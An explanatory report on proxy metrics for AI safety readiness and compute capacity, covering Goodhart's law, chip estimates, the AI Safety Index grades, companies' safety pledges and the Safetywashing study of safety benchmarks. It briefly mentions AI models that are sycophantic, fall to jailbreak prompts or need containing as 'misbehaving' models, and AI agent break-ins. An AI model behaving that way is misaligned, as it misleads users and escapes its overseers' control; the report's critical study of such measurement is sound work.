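# Proxy metrics for AI safety readiness and national compute capacity

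## What is a proxy metric, and what makes one trustworthy?

A proxy metric is something measurable that people use in place of something they cannot measure directly. Doctors use blood pressure as a proxy for the health of a patient's heart and arteries, and schools use exam marks as a proxy for learning. AI policy relies on proxies for safety readiness and national compute capacity. Safety readiness is the ability of an AI developer or a government to prevent, detect and contain harm from AI systems. National compute capacity is the amount of AI computing that a country could call on, now or next year. Officials, investors and researchers usually judge readiness from published policies, scorecards and test results, and capacity from counts of chips, megawatts of electricity and announced investment.

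### Why readiness and capacity need stand-ins

The best evidence of readiness would come from watching a developer deal with a serious failure, but such failures are rare. Suppose each developer had a one-in-twenty chance of a serious failure in any given year (an invented figure). Seven developers would together have about one failure every three years, far too few to show which of them copes best, and nobody wants more failures to learn from. Future compute capacity cannot be measured directly either, because next year's data centres do not exist yet.

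Secrecy is a common reason for using proxies. Chip companies mostly do not publish how many AI chips they sell, so Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI computing, estimated sales from financial data for its public database, *AI Chip Sales*. For Nvidia, the largest seller, it split the company's reported revenue among chip models and divided each part by an estimated price. Governments also lack data. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, concluded in *A blueprint for building national compute capacity for artificial intelligence* (2023) that no country had sufficient data on its own AI computing capacity.

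### Construct validity and predictive validity

Construct validity is the degree to which a measure captures what it is meant to measure. For example, people often use a published safety policy as a proxy for a company's ability to contain a failing model. The policy has construct validity only to the extent that companies with better policy documents are also better at containment. Predictive validity is the degree to which a measure forecasts later outcomes. A safety grade has predictive validity if developers with high grades later have fewer or milder incidents than developers with low grades. This is hard to test because serious failures are rare.

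Psychologists use the word "construct" for a quantity that can't be measured directly, such as a personality trait. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes two classic checks from psychological testing. Different measures of the same construct should agree with one another (convergent validity), and they should agree more closely than measures of different constructs do (discriminant validity). Applied to safety grades, this would mean that separate scorecards rank developers in a similar order, and that the order is not simply a ranking by company size. Agreement alone is weak evidence, because if every grader reads the same published documents, the grades will converge on the quality of those documents.

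*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) is the fullest survey of validity in AI measurement. It covers benchmarks, the standard sets of test questions and tasks on which researchers score AI models. From about 46,000 papers at leading conferences between 2018 and 2024, the researchers selected 445 that introduced a benchmark for language models. Twenty-nine experts then coded the papers for what each was meant to measure and how. Only 53.4% of the papers offered any evidence of construct validity, even though the reviewers could count an author's suggestion that a design better captured what users want. Just 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing models. Most papers defined what they measured, but nearly half of those definitions were contested, including that of "harmlessness". The percentages are somewhat imprecise, since two reviewers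 reading the same paper agreed only moderately often. Specialists build benchmarks with care and publish them for criticism, so there is little reason to expect a hastily assembled ranking to be more valid.

Researchers can occasionally check a proxy against the quantity it stands for. In late 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, disclosed how many chips of two recent generations the company had shipped outside China, and Epoch AI compared his totals with its own revenue-based estimates. Epoch had estimated 4.3 million chips for the older Hopper generation, against a disclosed 4 million, and about 2.5 million for the newer Blackwell generation, against 3 million, which is about 15% too low. These estimates are fairly close for counts inferred from accounts and price reports. The Hopper comparison is weaker evidence, however, because Epoch had adjusted its price assumptions partly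 in light of the same disclosure.

### Four kinds of evidence

Proxies also differ in how hard they are to fake. The ordering below is this report's own, and runs from the evidence that is usually easiest to fake to the evidence that is usually hardest.

| Kind of evidence | Example for a developer | Example for a country | What a fake requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement | A pledge to halt training if a model fails a safety test | An announced data centre site | A press release |
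| Resource | The budget and headcount of a safety team | Public money set aside for computing | Real spending, or creative labelling of existing staff and funds |
| Verified asset | A security control that an outsider has inspected | Chips that an outsider has seen installed | Deceiving the inspector |
| Performance under stress | Containing a misbehaving model in an unannounced drill | Keeping essential AI services running through a power failure | The ability itself, or advance knowledge of the test |

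A proxy metric is more trustworthy when it is harder to fake. A pledge takes almost no effort to make and is often easy to break. Spending and staffing are harder to fake, although a company can spend heavily on safety and improve it very little. To fake an inspected control or an installed chip, a company must deceive a witness or persuade one to collude. Performance under stress comes closest to measuring readiness directly, because a developer that contains a failing model in a realistic drill has shown that it can do so at least once.

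Amazon's Trainium2 chips show the difference between a claimed asset and a verified one. Amazon claimed that a million of them would be online by the end of 2025. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) compared that claim with an estimate for Amazon's campus at New Carlisle, Indiana, and the two agreed. But the estimate drew on Amazon's own statements as well as satellite data, so it was only partly an independent check. The documentation adds that nobody had confirmed that all the chips were running, though Amazon had very probably acquired them.

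The ordering has exceptions. In March 2026 the US Justice Department unsealed an indictment alleging that three people had conspired to divert restricted AI technology to China, in part by staging dummy servers to mislead inspectors. Fortune (2026) reported that Supermicro, the server maker whose compliance rules the alleged conduct would have broken, was cooperating with the investigation. If the allegations are true, the three faked evidence that ought to be hard to fake. Running a demanding calculation on the machines would have been a better check than counting them, because a dummy server cannot do one. Some statements are also more trustworthy than the ordering implies, such as a revenue figure in a listed company's accounts, because a false figure carries legal penalties.

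*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes four "AI Assurance Levels", which rise with how much an outside auditor may see. The lowest involves a few weeks of testing through the interface that paying customers use, plus a limited amount of non-public information. The next takes months at least, and adds partial access to the systems' inner workings, unredacted safety documents and staff interviews. Unlike the table above, which grades the thing inspected, these levels grade the depth of the inspection, so a deep audit of a company's pledges would still yield mostly pledges.

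### How people count compute

AI compute means the specialised chips and supporting systems that developers use to train and run AI models. Most of these chips are graphics processing units (GPUs) or similar chips, which do many calculations at once. The OECD's blueprint found no single unit that captures all aspects of compute, because the hardware and software come in so many combinations. Analysts use several partial units instead.

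The smallest unit of compute is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on a computer. The size of a training run is measured in total FLOP, and the speed of a chip in FLOP per second. A high-end AI chip such as Nvidia's H100 can do roughly 2,000 trillion simple (8-bit) operations per second at its peak.

Such numbers mean little to most readers, so analysts often convert a mixed stock of chips into H100-equivalents, the number of H100s with the same computing power. The formula that Epoch AI uses is

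H100-equivalents = number of chips × (peak 8-bit operations per second of the chip ÷ peak 8-bit operations per second of an H100).

Google's TPUv7, for example, does about 2.3 times as many operations per second as an H100, so a million of them count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents. A Trainium2 does about two-thirds as many, so a million of those count as roughly 670,000. Epoch chose the H100 because it was the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024. It calls the unit an "imperfect proxy" because a chip's real performance can differ from its specifications.

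Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the world's cumulative stock of AI chips at more than 15 million H100-equivalents in January 2026. A later edition of the Epoch AI methodology gives about 20 million. Both totals are estimates, and for most individual figures in the database, the top of Epoch's 90% confidence range is about twice the bottom. Counts also depend on the definition of a chip. Huang's slide showed six million Blackwell GPUs, rather than the usual count of three million, because he counted the two pieces of silicon inside each package separately.

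Megawatts measure the power that the equipment draws. Analysts like them because a power connection is harder to hide than a chip order. The 15 million H100-equivalents alone would draw over 10 gigawatts (10,000 megawatts), around twice New York City's average consumption. A whole data centre draws roughly double that, because it also powers servers, networking and cooling, so two megawatt figures are comparable only if they cover the same equipment. Converting either figure into chips takes further assumptions.

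A cloud region is a group of data centres in one place from which a cloud company rents out computing power. Each region contains one or more "availability zones", which are the smallest locations a customer can choose. *Measuring domestic public cloud compute availability for artificial intelligence*, a 2025 OECD working paper, counted regions by country. The OECD now counts zones and sorts them by the most capable chip available in each.

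All of these units can describe computing capacity at different stages, from announcement to use. Stated capacity is what a company or government says will exist, whether or not anyone has built it. Operational capacity is installed, has electricity and can run work. Utilisation is the share of operational capacity doing useful work. Epoch's chip totals fall between stated and operational capacity because they cover chips delivered and ready to install, some of which are not yet online.

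### Three ways a proxy fails

A proxy can measure the wrong thing. Rankings of national computing power often count the machines inside a country's borders, but *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) points out that location does not determine who uses a machine, since many customers rent computing from abroad. Such a count therefore does not tell a government how much computing its own researchers could use in an emergency. Ownership is not a reliable guide to use either. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) distinguishes the compute a developer uses from the compute it owns.

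A proxy can also measure only part of what it stands for. The OECD's method puts a zone in the top tier if it offers at least one top-tier GPU model. Cloud companies do not disclose how many GPUs each zone has, so a zone with a few dozen gets the same rating as one with tens of thousands. Tests of AI models also have such gaps. Bean and colleagues give the example of mathematics questions taken from an exam that bans calculators. The examiners chose easy numbers, so a model that struggles with large numbers could still score well.

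People can raise a proxy without improving the thing it stands for. Goodhart's law is the tendency of a measure to become less reliable once people are rewarded for raising it. The economist Charles Goodhart wrote in 1975 that any observed statistical regularity tends to collapse "once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". If customers and regulators reward long safety policies, developers will write longer ones, whether or not they get better at containing a failing model. *Robustness to fundamental uncertainty in AGI alignment* (2018) retells a case from French-colonial Hanoi, where officials paid a bounty for rat tails, and rat catchers cut off the tails and released the rats to breed.

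Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four mechanisms. The first, which they call regressional, requires no cheating. If a measure M is the true quantity G plus noise, selecting the highest M also selects for lucky noise. Suppose developers' safety scores average 50, and true readiness and noise are independent, bell-shaped and equally spread. The best estimate of true readiness for a developer that scores 80 is then 65, because half of its lead over the average is expected to be noise.

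In the extremal form, a relationship that held in the ordinary range breaks down at extreme values. Chip purchases may track usable computing well until a country runs short of electricity, after which more chips add no usable computing. In the causal form, the regulator's own action breaks the relationship. A published safety policy may be a sign of a careful company while publication is voluntary, but it no longer distinguishes careful companies once the law requires every company to publish one. In the adversarial form, someone with different aims learns how the measure works and games it, as the rat catchers did.

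Manheim and Garrabrant argue that how much a measure degrades depends on how much effort people put into raising it. A statistic that nobody has a stake in can therefore stay informative for longer than a headline score used to award contracts.

In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) distinguish a weak form of the law, in which pursuing the measure too hard does nothing for the true goal, from a strong form, in which it harms that goal. They prove that the outcome depends on how the gaps between measure and goal are distributed. The danger is greatest when most gaps are small but a few are enormous, because selecting hard on the measure then tends to pick out cases with enormous gaps. A developer that moved its engineers from monitoring models to polishing documents would be an example of the strong form, because its grade would rise while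 its readiness fell.

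## How are AI developers graded on safety?

The best-known safety grades for AI developers are probably those in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). The institute is a non-profit that campaigns for stronger controls on advanced AI. Its Index is a composite index, a single score made by scaling, weighting and combining many indicators. The Summer 2026 edition, published in July, is the fourth and the latest listed on the institute's website. The previous edition came out in December 2025, so the next is probably due around the end of 2026.

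### How the Index works

The Summer 2026 edition covers nine companies. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI are American or American-owned. Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Z.ai are Chinese, and Mistral is French. The institute chose them mainly by their models' rankings on Arena, a public leaderboard, and made sure to include at least one company each from North America, Europe and Asia.

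Staff at the institute collect evidence on 37 indicators, which they group into six domains:

- Risk Assessment (6 indicators): how a company tests its best model for dangerous capabilities, and whether outsiders check the tests.
- Current Harms (9 indicators): scores on safety benchmarks, protection of users' privacy, and similar measures. Two indicators are new in this edition, one on safety incidents and one on military use.
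- Safety Frameworks (4 indicators): the quality of a company's safety framework, its published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do when it finds them.
- Existential Safety (4 indicators): plans and research for controlling AI systems that match or exceed human abilities.
- Governance and Accountability (4 indicators): the company's legal structure and its treatment of whistleblowers.
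- Information Sharing (10 indicators): what the company publishes, which voluntary commitments it has signed, and how it lobbies on safety laws.

Most of the evidence is public, including research papers, company policies, news reports and model cards, which describe a new model and the tests its developer ran on it. The institute also emailed the companies a 35-question survey on 20 April 2026 about matters they rarely publish, such as the terms on which outsiders test their models. Five of the nine answered. Staff stopped collecting evidence on 3 June, so the grades do not take into account the break-ins by AI agents that became public in July 2026.

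Seven outside experts then grade the companies, including Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and Sneha Revanur, the founder of Encode, a youth group that campaigns for AI regulation. Each expert reads the evidence for the domains closest to their field and gives the companies letter grades in those domains. The grading sheets describe absolute standards, so in principle every company could get an A. Each expert decides how heavily to weigh each indicator within a domain.

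The institute converts the letters into numbers on the scale that American universities use. An A is worth 4.0, a B 3.0, a C 2.0, a D 1.0 and an F 0. A plus adds 0.3 and a minus subtracts 0.3. Two rounds of averaging produce the overall score:

domain score = average of the experts' grades for that domain

overall score = average of the six domain scores

The second step gives each domain one-sixth of the total, however many indicators it has. Three of the four governance indicators concern whistleblowing. If experts weighted the indicators within each domain equally, whistleblowing would make up 12.5% of the overall score. The indicator for dangerous-capability tests, one of six in its domain, would make up less than 3%. Nobody outside the panel knows the real weights, because each expert chooses their own.

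The Future of Life Institute published these results:

| Company | Score | Overall grade | Risk Assessment | Current Harms | Safety Frameworks | Existential Safety | Governance | Information Sharing | Answered survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ | Yes |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- | Yes |
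| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ | Yes |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | F | C- | D- | F | F | D | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D | No |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | D- | F | D | F | F | D | No |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | F | D- | F | F | F | D- | No |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F | F | F | F | F | D- | No |

The top three companies are well ahead of the rest, with third-placed Google DeepMind scoring almost 0.7 points higher than Meta. The weakest domain is Existential Safety, where six companies fail and the best grade is a D+. The experts criticized even the four highest-ranked companies for weakening earlier pledges to pause development. Since the previous edition, Meta has risen from sixth place to fourth and xAI has fallen from fourth to seventh.

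### From letters to scores

Anthropic's six domain grades average (2.3 + 2.7 + 2.7 + 1.3 + 3.0 + 3.3) ÷ 6 = 2.55, a little below its published score of 2.66. The two differ because the institute averages the exact domain scores, while the scorecard shows each domain only as a letter. Suppose three experts had given Anthropic a B-, a B- and a B for its safety framework. The domain score would be 2.8, but the scorecard would show a B-, which is worth 2.7.

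The institute also appears to round down when it converts scores to letters. It calls the numbers on its scale "grade boundaries", which suggests a company gets a B- only once its score reaches 2.7. All nine published scores are higher than the averages of the published letters, as expected if the letters are rounded down.

If the institute rounded to the nearest grade instead, Anthropic would have a B- and OpenAI a C+. xAI and DeepSeek would each have a D-, and Mistral would be the only company to fail. OpenAI's fall from a C+ in the previous edition to a C depends on 0.02 of a point, and one part of the full report still lists its grade as C+. The numerical scores are therefore a better guide than the letter grades.

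### Other ratings of developers

Stanford University's Foundation Model Transparency Index measures only how much companies disclose. Its researchers check 100 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company reveals how much computing power it used to train its model, and award one point for each yes. In the 2025 edition, the average score was 40. IBM came first with 95, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney came last with 14 each. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI scored in the middle.

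SaferAI, a non-profit research organisation, rates companies' risk management, mainly from their published safety frameworks. It looks at how a company identifies risks, whether it sets measurable limits for them, how it plans to reduce them, and who is responsible. In its July 2025 ratings, Anthropic scored 35%, OpenAI 33%, Meta 22%, Google DeepMind 20% and xAI 18%. SaferAI updated the ratings in July 2026, so these figures are not the latest.

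*A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) proposes grading companies' safety frameworks from A to F, using seven criteria and 21 more specific indicators. The criteria cover whether a framework would keep risks acceptable if the company followed it, whether the company is likely to follow it, and whether outsiders could judge both. The paper does not grade any companies, so it offers no ranking to compare with the others.

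In April 2026, Berkeley researchers published another assessment, which checked Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta against recommended risk-management practices. It found that the four followed them to varying degrees, according to eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026).

The published rankings are most consistent at the top and bottom. Anthropic and OpenAI came first and second in both SaferAI's 2025 ratings and the AI Safety Index, and xAI scored poorly in every ranking that included it. The rankings differ more in the middle. SaferAI put Meta slightly ahead of Google DeepMind, while the AI Safety Index put Google DeepMind well ahead overall and slightly ahead on safety frameworks. IBM, the most transparent company by Stanford's count, is not in the AI Safety Index.

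This agreement is less informative because the ratings share some of their evidence. The Future of Life Institute took its four Safety Frameworks indicators, and much of the evidence for them, from SaferAI, although the institute's own experts did the grading.

### How much rests on published documents

The institute describes its Index as an assessment of how responsibly companies develop AI. That overlaps with safety readiness but is broader, since it also covers lobbying and military contracts. eWeek adds that the scores do not certify how safely any particular model performs in use.

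Only four of the 37 indicators are scores on benchmarks that outside researchers maintain. A few others, including those on safety incidents and on companies' past treatment of whistleblowers, rely heavily on journalism and lawsuits. Most of the rest depend on what companies choose to publish or tell the institute. No indicator records how a company performed in a drill or an unannounced test of its ability to contain a failing model.

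In the grading sheets, Anthropic's entry on biological and chemical risks summarises about ten pages of the model card for Claude Opus 4.7. It lists the tests the company ran, including trials by nine biology experts and two chemistry experts, and the company's reasons for concluding that the model had not crossed its highest danger threshold. The entries for DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Mistral read "Not Mentioned". A company that ran such tests but kept the results private would get the same entry as one that ran none.

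Comparing the domains gives a rough test of construct validity. Current Harms depends least on companies' own documents, because the institute designed it to cover outcomes rather than commitments. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud each get a C- in that domain and Meta gets a D-. But Meta beats both on Safety Frameworks, where only Meta has a published framework, and finishes well ahead of them overall. For these companies, better documents did not go with a better record. The results are more consistent at the top of the table, where Anthropic leads both overall and on Current Harms.

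Relying on public documents may be especially unfair to Chinese companies. Chinese law requires AI companies to carry out security assessments and file information about their algorithms with regulators, so there may be evidence that foreign graders never see. The institute acknowledges this difficulty and gives its experts a summary of Chinese rules. However, unseen filings probably do not explain all of the low grades. The institute found no binding national rule in China that explicitly covers the most severe risks from advanced AI, so the filings may contain little about those risks.

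In Axios's *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, Mistral made a different complaint, arguing that the institute's approach penalises open models. Mistral publishes its models' weights, the numbers that a model learns in training, so that anyone can run and modify the models. It said its business customers can build in the safety controls they need. The complaint has some merit for particular indicators, such as whether a company stops customers from training away a model's safeguards, which is very hard to do once the weights are public.

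A company that publishes its model weights can still publish a safety framework or a whistleblowing policy. Mistral signed an international commitment in 2024 to publish a framework but, according to the institute, has not done so. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud also release open models, and both score more than twice as high as Mistral.

### What a company gains by answering the survey

The five companies that answered the survey ranked above the four that did not. Answering raises a company's score directly, because it is one of the ten Information Sharing indicators. With equal weights, moving from an F to an A on that indicator would add about 0.07 to the overall score. That is too little to lift Meta past Google DeepMind, but more than the 0.01 by which Z.ai, which answered, leads Alibaba Cloud, which did not.

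Survey answers can also earn credit under other indicators. Meta does not publish its full whistleblowing policy, but it described the policy in the survey, and the institute judged its quality reasonable. Answering does not always help, however, and a company with something to hide may do better by staying silent. Z.ai reported that it had commissioned no independent safety tests before releasing its model, and it failed Risk Assessment. OpenAI disclosed that outside testers had finished their work only after many of its own staff were using the model, and the institute criticised the company for this.

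xAI's fall is harder to interpret. The company had answered earlier surveys, did not answer this one, and dropped three places. It also failed Current Harms, where the experts criticised it over reports that people had used its Grok chatbot to make nude images of others, including minors. The published results do not show how much of the fall came from the missing survey.

Stanford researchers measured the effect of asking companies for information directly. For the first edition of their transparency index, in 2023, they searched for public information themselves. For the second, in 2024, they asked developers to submit reports. The average score rose from 37 to 58 out of 100, and developers disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 indicators each. This was a real improvement in transparency, but the same disclosures would raise a safety grade without making any model safer, at least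 at first.

The institute's chair, Max Tegmark, told Axios that companies' growing participation "shows that they care". It may, but companies would also take part if they cared mainly about their grades, as Goodhart's law would predict.

### How much the experts disagree

The institute keeps each expert's grades confidential, so outsiders cannot calculate how closely the experts agree. It also does not report how many experts graded each domain. Bean and colleagues, by contrast, published their reviewers' rate of agreement.

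The experts disagreed somewhat, especially about companies that publish little. Some found "not much to evaluate" in the governance of DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, while others pointed out that nobody had reported retaliation against whistleblowers there. All three companies got an F, which seems to reflect missing evidence more than known failures.

One expert's opinion could change the order of companies with very close scores. Suppose five experts graded a domain and one of them raised a company's grade by a full letter. The company's domain score would rise by 0.2 and its overall score by about 0.03. That would be enough to reverse the order of Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, but not to close the 0.38 gap between Anthropic and OpenAI.

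The experts could also share a bias, which averaging their grades would not remove. Axios notes that the institute has long called for aggressive action against catastrophic AI risks, and that its panel includes several prominent researchers who share those concerns. A strict panel would lower every company's grade, particularly on Existential Safety, without necessarily changing their ranking. The experts can see which company they are grading, so its reputation could influence its grades in several domains at once.

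One indicator reflects the institute's own views more directly. It gives credit for endorsing an October 2025 statement that calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025) noted that the chief executive of Z.ai had signed it. The institute lists the statement among its projects, so this indicator partly measures agreement with the institute's policy goals. A company could reject a ban and still be well prepared for a serious failure.

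A Delphi study, one of the methods Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung suggest, would make disagreement easier to see. Experts grade separately, read one another's anonymized reasons, and then revise their grades. Publishing the spread of grades before and after revision would show how closely the experts agree on each result.

### Is disclosure itself a safety practice?

The institute defends its emphasis on disclosure by arguing that openness makes AI safer. When a company publishes its model's standing instructions, outsiders can check whether the safeguards work as intended. When a company reports incidents and near misses, other companies can avoid repeating them.

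This is a good reason to have an Information Sharing domain, but a weaker one for letting missing documents lower a risk assessment grade, which is supposed to measure the testing itself. The institute concedes it is difficult to "distinguish between poor transparency and poor strategy and implementation".

Leaving out the Information Sharing domain barely changes the ranking. Averaging the other five letter grades keeps the top four companies and the bottom three in the same order. So companies that share more also tend to score better in the other domains. The published grades don't show whether this is because open companies are safer or because the experts can only give credit for safety work they can read about.

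The emphasis on documents also affects companies' incentives. The Future of Life Institute suggests on its website how each company could raise its future scores "with relatively modest effort". Some suggestions would require real changes, such as testing models before staff use them widely, while others mostly require a document, such as a published whistleblowing policy. If companies follow the easier suggestions first, their grades will rise faster than their readiness.

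The institute also acknowledges that it cannot verify what companies tell it and has to assume their official reports are true, which it calls a significant limitation given the stakes. It thinks the Index may undervalue safety culture, which is hard to document. Because the Index relies on benchmarks and recorded incidents, the institute thinks it probably understates the harm AI systems already cause.

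It also cannot assess how much companies invest in protecting their model weights from theft, because they rarely disclose this. A developer cannot shut down or repair a stolen copy of its model, so the grades omit a large part of its ability to contain the model.

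## Do published promises and test results show how safe a developer is?

Much of the evidence behind developers' safety grades comes from the companies' promises and from tests of their models. Some of the promises are now old enough to compare with what the companies did.

### OpenAI's pledge of computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to work out how people could control AI systems far more intelligent than themselves. It promised the team "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years", but disbanded it ten months later. In *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, Kahn (2024) reported for Fortune that the team never received anything close to that share.

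Kahn relied on about six anonymous sources, who said that OpenAI's leaders repeatedly refused the team's requests for chips. OpenAI did not respond to his questions. Jan Leike, who co-led the team with Ilya Sutskever, wrote publicly that it had sometimes been "struggling for compute", which supports the account.

The wording made the pledge hard to check. One source told Kahn that nobody had explained how to calculate the 20%. It could have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% a year until a large final instalment. The first would have required four times as much computing as the second. Under the third, OpenAI could have given the team very little for three years without breaking the pledge. In every case, the pledge covered only computing that OpenAI had secured by July 2023, so the promised amount would have become a smaller share of the total as the company bought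 more chips.

### Sixteen companies' promises to the White House

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, checked a larger set of promises. In 2023 and 2024, 16 companies signed eight voluntary commitments, including to test models for dangerous abilities, protect model weights and label AI-generated images. The researchers split the text into 30 yes-or-no indicators and looked for evidence in what the companies themselves had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers separately scored each of the 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 75.6%, and the whole group settled the rest.

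The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 77% and Microsoft with 73%. Apple came last with 13%, but it signed only in July 2024 and so had less time than the others.

The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where 11 of the 16 scored zero. The paper gives the average for this commitment as 17% in one place and 22.9% in another. With 11 zeros and a top score of 67%, the average cannot exceed 21%, so 17% is probably correct.

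As with the AI Safety Index, a low score may reflect missing evidence rather than a broken promise. Most of the commitments did not require companies to publish evidence, and they have good reason not to describe in detail how they guard their model weights.

Some points were also easy to earn. Several companies got full marks for labelling AI-generated images and audio because they did not make any. OpenAI got the point for advancing AI safety research even though it had disbanded its Superalignment team that year. The researchers gave credit for any adequate constructive step and did not use press reports, so Kahn's article could not affect the score.

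The scores also do not show whether signing changed what companies did. All 16 companies reported what their models could do, but this is good marketing, so they might have done it without signing. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies report, six months after making a commitment, what they have done to meet it and whether they would have done so anyway.

Some of the promises made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 are easier to check. Twenty companies agreed to publish safety frameworks, and eight of them had not done so, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). All twenty also agreed not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its severe risks below set thresholds. Nobody can check that promise until a company reaches a threshold, and the companies help decide where the thresholds are.

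### Anthropic's rewritten policy

Anthropic published the first safety framework of this kind, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The policy consisted of if-then rules. For example, if a model became able to give serious help with making biological weapons, Anthropic had to have stricter safeguards in place. If it could not do this in time, it would pause development. On 24 February 2026 the company replaced the policy with version 3.0, which dropped the pledge to pause.

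The new version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) justifies the change as a response to a collective action problem. It argues that if one developer pauses while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the cautious one can no longer do useful safety research. Anthropic (2026) also said in its announcement that its danger thresholds had turned out to be "far more ambiguous" than it expected, that the political climate had turned against regulation, and that no company could meet some of the higher security requirements alone. According to Semafor, one executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

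Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, write that the old rules also gave Anthropic an incentive to conclude that its models had not crossed a threshold, because crossing one could trigger expensive safeguards or a pause. Two weeks before the rewrite, the company had decided that Claude Opus 4.6 was still below a threshold for automating AI research. Anthropic (2026) admitted in its log of policy updates that it was becoming hard to rule out with confidence that the model had crossed this threshold, and that doing so required more subjective judgment than it would like. Outsiders had little way to tell whether the incentive had affected the decision.

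Version 3.0 still contains promises to delay, but they depend on competitors. Anthropic will hold back a highly capable model if the company clearly leads the field, or if it has strong evidence that all its close competitors have catastrophic risks under control and it has not yet matched them. Anthropic also keeps its existing safeguards and promises a report on its models' risks every three to six months.

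The old pledge was weaker than many people believed. From October 2024, a footnote allowed Anthropic to relax its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass a threshold without equivalent protections. Williams and Freund had already thought a pause unlikely, and concluded that openly dropping a promise is better than keeping one the company would not honour. But Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers thought Anthropic had broken its commitments, and that some now considered all such pledges worthless.

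### What a changeable pledge predicts

Anthropic changed its policy by following the policy's own procedure. Under version 3.0, the chief executive and the official in charge of the policy propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company. Anthropic must publish a new version by the day it takes effect, so it doesn't have to give advance notice. An outside reviewer checks about once a year whether the company has followed the policy's main procedures, but a company can pass such a check even after removing its most demanding promise.

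Anthropic's record suggests that a pledge that a company can change is a fair guide to what it will do when it can afford to keep the pledge. Anthropic promised stricter safeguards against chemical and biological misuse, introduced them in May 2025 and described the cost as reasonable. In the same month it narrowed the matching security standard to exclude theft by sophisticated insiders, arguing that the risks in question did not require such protection. The pledge to pause would probably have cost far more to keep, and the company withdrew it before having to act on it.

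A promise to pause is therefore weak evidence of how a company would behave in a crisis. Publishing a pledge has some value, because breaking or withdrawing it damages the company's reputation. But the damage may be small if competitors also abandon their pledges, and Axios reported that the AI Safety Index's experts accused all four top-ranked companies of "moving the goalposts".

A policy's history is more informative than its current text because it shows which promises the company gave up and when. The July 2026 edition of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* lists four further revisions since February. Not all of them loosened the rules; in April, for instance, Anthropic gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request outside reviews of its risk reports and to approve the reviewers.

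### Do safety benchmarks measure safety?

If-then promises also depend on tests, because someone has to determine whether a model has reached the danger threshold. Developers publish many test results, including scores on safety benchmarks, which measure properties such as truthfulness and resistance to misuse.

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, investigated whether these benchmarks measure anything other than how capable a model is. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks, which cover subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. They then combined the scores using principal component analysis, a technique that finds the weighted sum on which the models differ most:

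capability score = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w₁₂z₁₂

Each z is the model's score on one benchmark, rescaled so that every benchmark has the same average and spread. Each w is that benchmark's weight. This single number captured about 71% of the variation in the chat models' results.

The researchers ranked the models by capability score and again by each safety benchmark, and calculated the Spearman correlation between the two rankings. It is 100% if the rankings are identical, around zero if they are unrelated and −100% if one is the reverse of the other. The capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another, so a safety benchmark with a similar figure is hard to distinguish from a capability test. These are some of the results, with all scores arranged so that higher means safer:

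| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | The model recognises everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | It avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | It gives answers that people tend to prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | It treats demographic groups alike when making decisions | 33.2% |
| Human Jailbreaks | It resists prompts that people wrote to defeat its safeguards | −31.4% |
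| Sycophancy | It does not simply repeat the user's opinion | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biosecurity | It lacks knowledge that could help make biological weapons | −87.5% |

About half of the safety benchmarks correlated strongly with capability. A developer can raise its scores on these benchmarks by training a bigger model and then present the improvement as progress on safety, which Ren and colleagues call "safetywashing". Their example is a set of questions in BBQ, a test of social bias. These questions have clear right answers, and BBQ's creators included them only for comparison with ambiguous questions, but Google DeepMind reported results on them as a measure of safety.

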